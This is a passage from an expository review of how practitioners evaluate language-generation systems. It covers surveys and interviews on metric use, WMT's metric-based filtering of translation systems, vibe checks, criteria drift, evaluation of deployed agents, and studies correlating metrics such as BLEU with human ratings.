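A slight majority, 54%, favoured using as many metrics as possible. Van der Maden and colleagues quote the study's description of practitioners as being in an "in-between phase of just using everything they can find". Reusing metrics from other tasks was also common, with 57% of respondents doing so often or always.

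One reason practitioners gave for using several metrics is that no single metric covers what the others measure. This makes sense when a team knows what each metric is for. The developer of the meeting notices, for example, might use a question-answering metric to check the day and a word count to check brevity, and neither could replace the other. But it is a weak reason to add ROUGE to BLEU, because both reward shared wording.

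Practitioners also need to compare new systems with old ones, for which BLEU may be the only published score. A team that prefers a newer metric will usually report it alongside BLEU, and the next team then needs both scores for comparison. The list of metrics can keep growing even if nobody becomes more confident in the older ones.

Reviewers also add to the pressure to use familiar metrics. A researcher who leaves one out risks being asked to add it or having the paper rejected, while including it takes almost no effort. According to van der Maden and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues argue that the need to publish favours familiar metrics over ones that suit the context.

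Available data also limit the choice. Many datasets include the reference texts that common metrics need, but measuring whether patients understand their discharge summaries would require recruiting patients.

Three of these reasons (old baselines, reviewers and data) make the kitchen-sink approach reasonable for an individual researcher, even one who does not believe that every reported metric measures quality. But a reader who sees six scores cannot tell which ones the team considered informative and which it included to satisfy a reviewer. Reusing metrics from other tasks also makes scores harder to interpret, because a metric that suits translation may not suit chatbots, where a good answer may share hardly any words with the reference.

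These reasons may also explain why Schmidtová and colleagues found that researchers reported several automatic metrics per paper but rarely justified them.

### Using metrics to choose what people rate

Some practitioners told Zhou and colleagues that they sent a system to crowd workers only if its automatic scores were good. This saves money, but if a metric wrongly gives a system a low score, there are no human ratings to correct the mistake. The metrics therefore have far more influence than is apparent from a table of final results.

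Suppose the company with the meeting notices is choosing between five systems but can have people check only three. It keeps the three with the highest BLEU scores. The figures below are invented, and the last column shows what people would find if they checked all five.

| System | BLEU | Do people check it? | Correct notices out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | Yes | 81 |
| B | 0.71 | Yes | 86 |
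| C | 0.69 | Yes | 84 |
| D | 0.58 | No | 95 |
| E | 0.41 | No | 60 |

System D rewords its notices freely, so it scores poorly on BLEU, but it makes by far the fewest errors. The company will choose B and can truthfully say that human evaluation supported the choice. It will never learn that D was better, because it did not collect the ratings that would have shown this. The filter correctly excluded system E, which had a low score and was also bad.

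Public competitions use the same filter. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, runs the best-known comparison of translation systems. In 2024 it received more systems than it had the resources to have people rate, as Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*. The organisers ranked the systems by the average of two learned metrics, then sent 10 to 15 per language pair to human raters. They excluded closed commercial systems outside the top third and openly licensed systems outside the top two thirds. They also stopped at the first large gap in the scores. The automatic ranking became the official result for the systems they left out.

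A record 36 teams entered in 2025. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that usually passed 18 systems per language pair. Eight places went to the best-scoring "constrained" systems, which had to be fairly small and openly available, and the rest went to the highest-scoring remaining systems. For most languages, the organisers this time combined five scores, two from LLM judges and three from learned metrics.

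Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair, but did considerably worse with human raters. The best system overall was instead Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which beat the other models in 14 language pairs.

Human raters still evaluated Gemini, but a stricter filter could have excluded it. For translation from English into Egyptian Arabic, it ranked eighth of 37 systems on the combined automatic score, but its position depended heavily on the metric. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, gave it the highest score, while CometKiwi, a learned metric that works without a reference, placed it joint 18th with another model. An organiser who relied on CometKiwi alone and could afford human evaluation for only ten systems would have excluded Gemini for this language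 pair.

Systems can also earn high scores without translating better. A developer can train a model to do well on a particular metric, or have it produce several translations and keep the one that scores highest on that metric. The organisers warned that such systems might rank too high and combined several kinds of score to reduce the problem. They also acknowledged that learned metrics tend to correlate with one another and that some teams had used the same LLM-judge method when building their systems.

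### Rating every system without a larger budget

WMT dropped this filter for its next competition. WMT (2026) announced that it would have people rate all submitted systems except obviously broken ones, and would not publish a preliminary ranking based on automatic scores. It might still remove the worst unconstrained systems if it received an extremely large number of submissions.

To make this affordable, the organisers planned to collect more human ratings for some systems than for others. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can work. People first rate a few outputs from every system, five in the paper's tests. Software ranks the systems by these ratings and chooses which one people rate next, with a probability proportional to 1/rank. It updates the ranking as new ratings arrive. With 15 systems, the current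 leader would get about 30% of the later ratings and the system in last place about 2%. A system that metrics underrate can still rise, because the ranking depends on human ratings.

Zouhar and colleagues tested the method by replaying ratings from 37 earlier WMT comparisons. They measured agreement with the full human ranking on a scale where 1 is perfect, giving more weight to errors near the top. Average agreement was 0.951, compared with 0.924 when every system received the same number of ratings. The gain is modest, and the test did not compare the method with a metric filter. It also could not cover systems that nobody had rated, such as those the filters removed in 2024 and 2025.

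Raters who see mostly good translations may still become stricter as they work. Even so, the method seems a better use of money than a metric filter when the aim is to find the best system. Zouhar and colleagues note that automatic metrics are less accurate for the strongest models, so a filter is most likely to make mistakes among the best systems, where the choice matters most. A filter is easier to defend when it removes only systems that plainly do not work.

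### Fairness and the people an evaluation leaves out

Zhou and colleagues also examined the ethical considerations built into evaluation practices. The choice of a criterion or rater can favour some people over others, even when it looks purely technical.

People disagree about what sounds fluent. "The report needs finished by Friday" is ordinary English in much of Scotland, but a rater from London may mark it as a mistake. It would also get a lower BLEU score if the reference had "needs to be finished". A team that treats fluency as grammaticality, and judges grammar by a standard textbook, will report that a system is less fluent when it has only written in a different dialect.

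Each method that respondents trusted more than metrics can also exclude people. Developers who inspect outputs themselves judge by their own knowledge and habits. Crowd workers include only people who have joined the platform and meet the team's conditions. Usage data, the most trusted method, come only from people who use the product. A patient who cannot follow a health chatbot and gives up after one message contributes far less data than a satisfied patient.

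Researchers may also not know whether a metric works for less widely used languages. The 2025 WMT organisers used a combination of learned metrics and LLM judges as their filter for most languages. For Bhojpuri and Maasai they used only chrF++, which counts matching runs of characters and words, because nobody had established whether the other metrics were reliable in these languages. They noted that chrF++, like BLEU, has repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgement.

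Cost also affects which texts people evaluate. The organisers of the same competition chose subjects such as news and social media partly because raters could judge them without specialist knowledge. That is reasonable for a general test, but the ranking may not apply to translations of medical text such as hospital discharge summaries.

### How far the percentages can be trusted

The survey's small size creates considerable uncertainty. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives a certain answer, the usual 95% margin of error is:

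margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Of the 61 respondents, 54% favoured using as many metrics as possible. The margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the true share of practitioners who hold this view could be anywhere from a minority of about 42% to a majority of about 67%. The survey therefore does not prove that most practitioners hold it.

The formula also assumes a random sample, but Zhou and colleagues recruited volunteers, many of them through their own contacts. These volunteers may think about evaluation more than other practitioners do, and so may trust metrics less. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have a smaller margin of error but could have the same bias.

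Some respondents probably also skipped questions. The shares who called metrics and their own inspection reliable, 50% and 71%, seem to come from slightly fewer than 61 people, because no whole number of people out of 61 rounds to either percentage.

A more serious problem is that the survey results don't show that distrust of metrics explains the kitchen-sink approach. Half of respondents did not call metrics reliable and 54% wanted as many as possible, but these may be largely different people. The overlap could be as small as 4% of respondents (54% + 50% − 100%), or two or three people, in which case nearly everyone who wanted more metrics also trusted them. It could also be as large as 50%, in which case everyone who doubted the metrics wanted more of them.

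The published totals are not enough to determine which explanation is closer to the truth. A table showing how each respondent answered both questions would help, although even a strong association would not prove that distrust was the cause. The reasons practitioners gave are better evidence, especially the complaint that no metric covers what the others measure. These reasons show that weak trust in any single metric is one motive for reporting many, but not how common that motive is.

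The 54% figure also records an opinion. Someone can favour reporting every available metric and still report two because of a deadline.

### Two later misreadings

Van der Maden and colleagues describe two of the survey's results inaccurately. They write that 77% of respondents conduct evaluations "primarily" to report results in academic papers, not to guide decisions about deployment. But respondents could select every goal that applied, and they were not asked which was their main one, so any of the 77% who selected papers could also have selected deployment. The error matters to companies because it makes the survey seem to have little to do with people who build products.

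van der Maden and colleagues also write that 71% trust manual inspection "over" automated approaches. The respondents rated the reliability of each method separately and did not choose between them. Someone who called both methods reliable would be included in the 71%. The separate figures imply that between 21% and 50% called their own inspection reliable and did not say the same of metrics, assuming that the same people rated both. Others may have rated both as reliable but preferred one of them, which these percentages cannot reveal.

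Neither error undermines their broader caution that the survey sampled mostly academics and predates the boom in large language models. Yang and colleagues found that researchers have since added LLM judges to their evaluations while continuing to report BLEU and ROUGE, but papers cannot show whether teams that build products have done the same.

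## Interviews with teams building products on language models

The 2022 study sampled mostly academics, who had to satisfy reviewers and compare their systems with older ones. A team that sells a chatbot seldom has to do either, but its customers notice when the answers are wrong. In interviews, such teams express many of the academics' doubts about metrics but often respond to them differently.

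### What Microsoft's developers reported

In *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people who were building language models into Microsoft products. They then emailed a survey to 12,878 employees who had contributed to repositories containing language-model code. Of the 332 who replied, 182 went on to the questions about language models. Because fewer than 3% replied, the survey's percentages may not represent even Microsoft's own developers.

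Many of these developers were used to software tests that either pass or fail. One interviewee said the hardest question was "What is a bug?", which had caused many arguments. Another described engineers who expect every test to pass and so treat 63 benchmark failures as 63 things to fix, when the failures may only show the system's limits.

van der Maden and colleagues quote three figures from this survey and misreport two of them.

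| Figure | As later quoted | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| 76.6% | Share of effort that teams spend on manual testing | Share of respondents who reported manual effort |
| 36.3% | Share of teams with proper evaluation mechanisms | Share of respondents who reported that such mechanisms were lacking or inconsistent |
| 46.5% | Share who reported choosing metrics ad hoc | The same |

The 76.6% could include people who read outputs for only an hour a month, so the figure gives little idea of how teams divide their time. The second error reverses the finding. Even so, the other 63.7% did not necessarily have good mechanisms, because some may have had no view.

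The survey also found that 31.2% of respondents saw teams relying on well-known metrics without considering whether those metrics suited the product. This finding comes closest to the conflation in the 2022 interviews, but a hurried team can pick an unsuitable metric while knowing that it differs from the quality it is supposed to measure.

Of the respondents, 57% had defined custom metrics with colleagues or with experts such as linguists, and 54.4% had combined mechanical measures with judgements of quality. One team, whose software writes concluding slides, counted bullet points and measured sentence length, but also assessed whether the source supported the content.

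About half of respondents (50.6%) had used LLM judges, while 65.6% reported that evaluations by language models were unreliable. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16% had both used judges and reported this problem. The 2022 pattern of heavy use and limited trust therefore seems to have continued with LLM judges, a newer kind of metric. Only 3.3% had tried judges and not found them useful. An unreliable judge can still save work, and some teams used one for a first pass and then had people review its verdicts. Others used judges needlessly, for example to check the syntax of generated code, which ordinary software can do exactly.

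In 2022, 89% of respondents called usage data reliable. Microsoft's developers had plenty of usage data, but 30.3% of them reported that it gave only weak signals about output quality. Privacy rules stopped them from reading customers' conversations, so they tracked signals such as whether people kept a suggestion and how often the model apologised. One team showed users an LLM judge's rating of a response and asked whether they agreed, which let the developers compare the two ratings without seeing the text.

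### Ten activities and five difficulties

Teams at Microsoft can use shared evaluation tools and get help writing tests from data scientists. To learn how people manage without such support, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Seven of them worked for organisations with more than 500 people. Their products included legal research tools, voice assistants for cars and software that turns clinical conversations into reports. Most of the practitioners used existing models through a provider's interface, so they could change the prompt but not the model.

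The researchers grouped what these people did into ten activities. The last column shows how many people described each activity, not how often they did it.

| Activity | Example | People |
|---|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | Trying out prompts and forming a gut feeling | 12 |
| Collecting user feedback | Thumbs up or down; watching people use the product | 17 |
| Working with experts | Lawyers check legal answers | 15 |
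| Running automated tests | BLEU, ROUGE or an LLM judge | 13 |
| Working out criteria | "Useful" becomes "saves money or improves quality" | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | Picking one number that managers can follow | 14 |
| Making methods reusable | Turning one-off checks into a test pipeline | 11 |
| Agreeing on terms | Workshops on what the team is evaluating | 13 |
| Documenting decisions | Cards that define each metric | 6 |
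| Arguing for evaluation | Making a case for time and money | 10 |

A vibe check can be fairly systematic. A designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters and asked whether each line sounded like a real person when spoken aloud. She recorded marks out of ten in a large spreadsheet, which made the prompts easier to compare. She still called the result "based on vibes", since every mark was her own judgement of how the lines sounded.

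Developers sometimes learned from watching users that they had the wrong criterion. In one test of a voice assistant, the model did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff called it a bug, but the user was delighted and thought the system had done exactly what was asked. A thumbs-up rating would have recorded that the user was pleased, but not that the user and the staff disagreed about what the system was for.

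Ten of the 19 interviewees had trouble agreeing with colleagues on the aims of evaluation, 13 had trouble defining quality, and 13 struggled to choose a method. Ten faced practical obstacles, such as unstable services and the cost of experts. The most common difficulty, which 17 described, was using the results to improve the product.

### From "engaging" to a list of quality markers

One interviewee worked on educational software that generates stories. His team wanted the stories to be engaging, but that goal was too vague to test. The interviewee started by reading outputs and asking himself why he liked or disliked each one, and over time he built a long list of what he called quality markers. "Engaging" came to mean the quality of the storyline and how well the interaction worked.

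He then gave the list to a language model as evaluation criteria. Numerical scores helped him less than specific examples of where a story was strong or weak. He made the final decision himself. He kept his prompts in a shared document so he could update the criteria later.

In measurement theory terms, he produced a systematised concept by working backwards from his own judgements. Colleagues could now apply his idea of "engaging" or dispute it, but the list recorded one adult's taste. To find out if it measured engagement, the team would have to check whether pupils stayed interested in the stories that rated highly on it.

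### The criterion that people rejected least

A researcher at a larger company held a meeting to find out what her colleagues meant by the quality of a chatbot. The designers and product managers were thinking about users' experience, while she and the AI engineers meant something quite different. They eventually settled on groundedness, meaning that the documents a customer supplied support the chatbot's answer. The product managers found this the easiest criterion to understand, and the group was "rejecting [it] the least". Colleagues had dismissed relevance as too hard to measure.

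Groundedness matters because a chatbot that invents company policy can do real damage, but it is an incomplete measure of quality. If an employee asks about parental leave and the chatbot accurately quotes the rules on sick leave, the answer is fully grounded but useless. A team that tracks only groundedness could improve its score while more employees fail to get an answer to their question.

The agreement also left out the threshold. When the researcher asked what the team would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, the best reply was that they would "monitor for trends". Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product.

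### Why the results did not lead to improvements

van der Maden and colleagues call this difficulty the results-actionability gap and give two main reasons for it. The first is that feedback often describes a general impression. A young Black woman told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising, which the developers had not noticed. Her comment was valid and important, but it did not tell them whether to change the tone, the length of the replies, the chatbot's persona or the order of the conversation.

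A score can have many causes. A chatbot that answers from documents has a search component, a prompt, a model and various settings, any of which could produce a bad answer. If a team can change six things and has three options for each, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible versions. One interviewee said it was hard to improve on a score of 4.6 out of ten without knowing what had caused it.

The researchers recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the effect. From any starting point, that means testing 12 alternatives instead of 728. However, this method can miss improvements that require two changes at once. For example, retrieving more documents may help only if the team also gives the model room to read them, so either change alone would look useless. Checking the stages separately can narrow the search. If a team finds that the retrieved documents do not contain the answer, it can rule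 out rewriting the prompt as a fix.

Neither reason fully explains the groundedness case, in which nobody had agreed to act on a bad score, even one with an obvious cause. Timing also matters. Another interviewee described teams that learned of problems late, launched anyway and never fixed them. He preferred to list what must not happen, turn each item into a requirement and attach every test to a requirement. A failed test then identifies the broken requirement, which helps a team decide whether the failure is serious, though they may still have to search for the faulty component.

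Of the 19 people interviewed, 17 described this difficulty, though some of them had adjusted their prompts in response to feedback. The researchers have not tested whether their recommended strategies close the gap.

### Doubts about metrics, but fewer of them

Distrust of automatic metrics recurs in these interviews. One engineer called public benchmarks "bordering on useless" for his product, and another interviewee rejected LLM judges as an untraceable black box. van der Maden and colleagues conclude that practitioners still conflate criteria with measurements, but the evidence for this is more mixed, since 14 of the 19 interviewees described deliberately working to turn vague qualities into things they could assess.

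The 2022 participants often responded to doubtful metrics by adding more metrics, while those interviewed in 2025 tended to choose fewer. One data scientist wanted only metrics that he could easily interpret and "actively do something to improve".

A single number can also conceal what a team needs to know. A data scientist working on content moderation reported only the F1 score, because her colleagues could follow one number even if they did not know what it meant. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful posts that the system flags:

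F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 score of 0.72, and so does a system with these values reversed. The first misses 40% of harmful posts, while 40% of the posts that the second flags are harmless. These problems have different remedies, so the team would need to know both precision and recall to choose one. F1 was useful here for communication rather than for improving the product.

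The change from many metrics to few may reflect the participants' jobs more than the arrival of large language models, since product teams have no reviewers to satisfy and evaluation takes time they could spend on the product. Not all product teams prefer fewer metrics. At Microsoft, one interviewee had created a metric with about ten dimensions, and 58.1% of survey respondents had used new or multiple kinds of usage data.

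### How people compare models informally

Users who choose between models also rely on vibe checks. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers for *From Feelings to Metrics*, and 82% said they had tested models this way. Most tried tasks from their own work or compared answers side by side. When judging the answers, 92% considered correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the output fitted their way of working. The volunteers came from social media and nearly all had technical backgrounds, so the practice is probably less common among the general public.

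The researchers also analysed 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news articles and videos. They define vibe-testing as adapting both the input and the criteria for judging the output. They list seven aspects of the input, such as how much context the user gives, and 11 of the output, such as tone and how much mental effort it demands. Two careful people can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same models if they ask for different things or want different things from the answer.

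To test this idea, Itzhak and colleagues automated it for programming problems. They wrote descriptions of four imagined users, each with preferences about answers. A language model rewrote each problem as each user might ask it, and LLM judges then compared two models' answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer was correct, it won regardless of style. The table gives the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on one set of 100 problems.

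| Imagined user | Original wording | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Neutral rewording made little difference, so a change of wording alone does not explain the shift. The researchers attribute it to GPT-5.1 tending to give concise solutions unless asked for more, whereas GPT-OSS-20B explains like a tutor. On the original problems, a beginner would therefore prefer GPT-OSS-20B. If the beginner asked for an explanation, either model could give one, and the comparison would become more informative. The effect was much weaker for some other pairs of models. With two Qwen models, the beginner preferred the larger one 54% of the time under both the original and the personalised wording.

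There is little evidence that people would agree with the LLM judges about the personalised wording. Six graduate students checked 32 of the comparisons. They agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time on the original wording, but only eight of the comparisons used personalised wording, and those results were inconclusive. The shift in the last column may therefore partly reflect the LLM judges' preferences. The experiment also concerns programming, where tests can establish correctness, so its results may not apply to stories or advice.

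This automated method needs a description of the user's preferences before it starts, but the storywriter's experience suggests that people may not know what they prefer until they have read some outputs.

### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this directly in *Who Validates the Validators?* and named it criteria drift. Their tool, EvalGen, suggests criteria, writes several automatic checks for each one and prompts the user to mark sample outputs good or bad. It then keeps the checks that agree best with the user's marks. This method assumes that the user applies a stable standard.

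Nine practitioners who had experience building on language models each tried the tool for up to 40 minutes. They used it to evaluate a system that picked out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and described each in a sentence. The researchers noticed two kinds of change as the practitioners graded.

Some participants added criteria when they saw a kind of mistake they had not anticipated. Others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those with mostly proper nouns. One of them twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks, so EvalGen was learning from a standard the participant no longer held.

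Participants also sometimes meant different things by the same criterion. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output. One meant that the system should ignore "#Nike", while another would accept "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the "#" character and suited only the second participant. Any software would have had to ask the two participants what they meant to satisfy them both.

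Shankar and colleagues conclude that evaluators cannot fully define their criteria before they judge any outputs. They compare evaluators to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover what mistakes students make. They also doubt that more time would let evaluators finalize their criteria, because the criteria depended partly on the outputs that people had seen. A new model makes new kinds of mistakes, which may require new criteria.

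The observation is convincing, but nine short sessions cannot show that criteria never settle. Most participants were judging a task that the researchers had chosen, and people who had spent a year with their own product and its users might begin with firmer views. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) later described a similar change in marking criteria during the training of a model. The revised criteria came to include support from evidence and a warning against answers that list too much. Such changes suggest that new outputs can expose real gaps in a marking scheme, apart from any inconsistency in the people who use it.

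Drift in grading criteria makes comparisons unfair if a team ignores it. Suppose a team grades system A on Monday and fails every output with a wrong item. On Tuesday, it decides that one wrong item in three is acceptable and grades system B by the new rule. B may appear better even if the two systems are identical. The team can avoid this by regrading A's outputs under the new rule or by mixing the two systems' outputs from the start.

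The team cannot tell from regrading whether the new rule is an improvement. An evaluator who reads 50 outputs may discover what users need, or may just get used to what the model can do. The team can judge the change by whether the reason for it concerns the purpose of the text, such as "readers can easily ignore one wrong name", or only what the model can do, such as "the model rarely gets all three right".

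A team can allow for criteria drift and still define a quality before measuring it and register the definition before an experiment. It can revise its criteria freely while reading one set of outputs, then fix them and grade a second set that nobody has seen. Some criteria don't need this exploration. A hospital knows before reading any discharge summaries that the date of the blood test must be right, though it may not foresee every way a summary can confuse a patient.

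### Is informal testing a stopgap?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in an engineering article that teams can get surprisingly far with manual testing and intuition while they build a prototype. Problems start once the product has many users and they complain that it feels worse after an update. The developers have no way to check this, so they guess, fix what they can reproduce and hope that nothing else has broken.

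van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal testing may be a lasting adaptation to language models. They give four reasons: general-purpose models behave unpredictably in specific settings; outputs vary and often have no single right answer; familiar metrics do not indicate what to change; and new evaluation tools take too long to learn. They want researchers to help teams make their informal methods more systematic instead of replacing them.

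Of these reasons, the lack of a single right answer is a more lasting problem than the others, because different users can reasonably want different things. Tools may become easier to learn, and a team can write tests for its own setting. Teams can also measure a model whose output varies. An interviewee who complained that a model worked "two times in five" had already made a rough measurement, and could run the model 100 times for a better estimate.

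Criteria drift is another argument for informal reading. A metric can count only the faults that somebody has thought to look for, so someone has to read outputs to discover the others. But reading is not a good way to check hundreds of known cases after every update, because people get tired and their standards shift. The two views are therefore compatible if teams read outputs to find out what matters and run fixed tests to make sure that old faults have not returned.

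The interviewees mostly wanted more formal methods. One called current practice "not at all scientific", and 11 described attempts to make their methods reusable. Van der Maden and colleagues attribute this dissatisfaction partly to training that favours numbers. Finding out whether those teams would keep their vibe checks once they had good tests would require following them over time, because the interviews covered only a few months in 2025.

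### Teams that deploy agents

Agents are systems in which a language model uses tools to carry out a multi-step task, such as gathering a patient's records and preparing a request for insurance approval. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied 20 such projects through interviews and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in use or on trial. They collected the data between April and November 2025.

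Only 31 people answered the survey question about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% had people check outputs, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, and 39% combined LLM judges with human checks, so the figures do not show which method each relied on most, although the abstract states that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". With so few answers, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

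The interviews show why human checks are common. Tests can show within minutes whether generated code works, but an AI insurance agent's mistakes may come to light only when a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money. In 15 of the 20 projects, the team had no set of test cases with expected answers and relied on methods such as user feedback and A/B tests. The teams that used LLM judges also used human reviewers. In some projects, the judge gave a confidence score for each response, and experts reviewed the low-scoring responses along with a random sample of the rest, which can reveal cases where the judge was confident but wrong.

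Pan and colleagues suggest that human checking may remain a deliberate design choice. In many of these systems, the agent proposes an action and an expert approves it, so the check protects the user as well as evaluating the agent. A team could keep this check even if it had excellent metrics. One therefore cannot tell from the survey's percentages how many teams check outputs by hand only because they lack a better way to measure quality.

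Teams also liked measures that were easy to act on. They commonly compared how long a job took with and without the agent. This extrinsic evaluation suits a team whose goal is to save time, but it would not show whether the agent finished sooner by leaving something out.

More recent work describes a move towards formal tests. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 builders of software-engineering agents between February and May 2026 and surveyed 80. They found that teams increasingly define their evaluations early and use them to guide development, instead of testing only at the end. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) reports that these tests, which developers call *evals*, also serve as conditions for release. But *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) still describes agent evaluation as largely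 manual, with experts designing metrics and developers inspecting failures one by one.

Lyu and colleagues report that evaluation signals can be unreliable even in software engineering, where tests can check code quickly. Agents may also behave differently after a provider updates the underlying model, even though the team has changed nothing.

The interviewees also described teams that treated tests as the authority on correct behaviour simply because the tests existed. The 2022 interviews showed a similar confusion of metrics with criteria. For example, if a test expects a date in the wrong format, an agent that writes the correct format will fail, and a team that trusts the test will change the agent to write the wrong one. The team can correct the test only if someone remembers what the date was for.

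## Experiments on whether metrics track quality criteria

The interviews and surveys record what practitioners think of their metrics. To test whether these opinions are correct, researchers compare a metric's scores with human ratings of the same texts.

### Correlation per text and per system

Once people have rated outputs from several systems on a criterion such as fluency, researchers measure how closely the ratings and the metric's scores move together, often with Pearson's correlation coefficient. For metric scores x and human ratings y, with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

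r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Pearson's coefficient is 1 when the ratings plotted against the metric form a rising straight line, and 0 when there is no linear trend. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on how closely the metric and the raters agree on the order of the texts.

When researchers correlate a metric with human ratings, each data point can be a single text or a system's average over all its texts, and this choice greatly affects the result. Wei (2019) reports in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* that for translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 per system but below 0.5 per text.

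Averaging explains much of the gap between text-level and system-level correlations. Suppose each system has one fixed level of quality, differences in quality account for 4% of the variance in a metric's scores for single texts, and the other 96% is random error. The correlation with quality is then √0.04 = 0.2 per text. Averaging each system's scores over 500 texts divides the error variance by 500, from 96 to about 0.19, and raises the correlation to √(4/4.19) = 0.98.

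A longer test averages out only random errors, so it would not correct BLEU's bias against systems that reword freely. The number of systems also matters. Wei recommends at least five, but with exactly five, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to differ from zero under the usual significance test.

The correlation figure a team needs depends on how it will use the scores. Per-system correlation is enough for choosing between two translation systems, but a hospital that wants software to hold back bad discharge summaries needs a metric that works on single texts. BLEU can be badly wrong on single texts. In Wei's examples, a two-word translation that left a name in Chinese characters got a BLEU score of 0.71, though raters scored it very low, and a good rewording of a sentence about two factories closing got 0.07.

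Wei also advises researchers to ask raters one question about overall quality, because results for two criteria are confusing. This makes it easier to pick the best metric, but researchers can't tell from a high correlation with overall quality whether the metric tracks fluency, accuracy or both. The 2025 paper *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* is about the trade-off between fluency and accuracy in translation.

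### Twenty-one metrics in 2017

In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) collected 2,460 short descriptions of hotels and restaurants from three systems that turned structured data into sentences. Three crowd workers gave each description separate scores from 1 to 6 for informativeness (whether it gave all the useful information in the data), naturalness (whether a native speaker could have produced it) and quality (defined in the question as grammatical correctness and fluency).

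Eleven of the 21 metrics, including four versions of BLEU, compared the wording or meaning of the output with a reference text. The other ten needed no reference and measured properties such as sentence length, misspellings and ease of reading. The table gives the range of per-text Spearman correlations across the three datasets.

| Metric | Informativeness | Naturalness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
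| BLEU (runs of up to four words) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| ROUGE | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| METEOR | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Words per sentence | 0.03 to 0.14 | −0.23 to −0.14 | −0.23 to −0.06 |

Longer sentences tended to get higher ratings for informativeness and lower ratings for naturalness. The highest correlation for any single system and dataset was only 0.33, for the number of words per sentence, and it did not hold for other systems and datasets.

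Noisy ratings partly explain the low correlations. The raters' overall agreement was only moderate (0.45, where 1 is perfect), and for informativeness on one restaurant dataset it was 0.16. That would limit any metric's correlation to about 0.6 if 0.16 describes one rater, or about 0.4 if it describes all three together. But raters agreed much more about the informativeness of the hotel descriptions (0.41), where the best correlation was still only 0.14.

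A better explanation is that most of the outputs were good. Raters gave 79% of them high marks for informativeness and no more than 7% low marks on any criterion. ROUGE's correlation with the ratings was 0.50 among outputs with low informativeness and 0.08 among the rest. One system's output, "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello", received a median rating of 6 out of 6 but averaged only 1.4 on the word-overlap metrics when they were converted to the same scale. Word-overlap metrics can help developers find poor outputs, but they are of little use for ranking good ones, which make up most of what today's systems produce.

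Novikova and colleagues were more optimistic about using the metrics to compare whole systems, because the word-overlap metrics and the informativeness ratings ranked the same system higher on all three datasets. This evidence is weak, since there were only three comparisons, each between two systems, and chance alone would produce agreement on all three one time in eight. The quality ratings were higher for the other system on two of the datasets, although those differences were not statistically significant.

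### Translation metrics in 2025 and 2026

Machine translation researchers repeat this kind of experiment every year at WMT. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested 48 automatic evaluators. At the system level, they checked whether each evaluator preferred the same system in a pair as human raters did, with similar statistical confidence. At the text level, they counted how often the evaluator ranked two translations of the same source in the same order as a rater had, with an allowance for ties. A perfect score on either measure is 1, and the scores are averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

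| Evaluator | What it compares | Per system | Per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (LLM judge) | Translation and source | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 (LLM judge) | Translation and source | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Meaning of translation and reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Characters in translation and reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Words in translation and reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
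| COMET-22 (learned metric) | Translation, source and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Translation alone | 0.572 | 0.494 |

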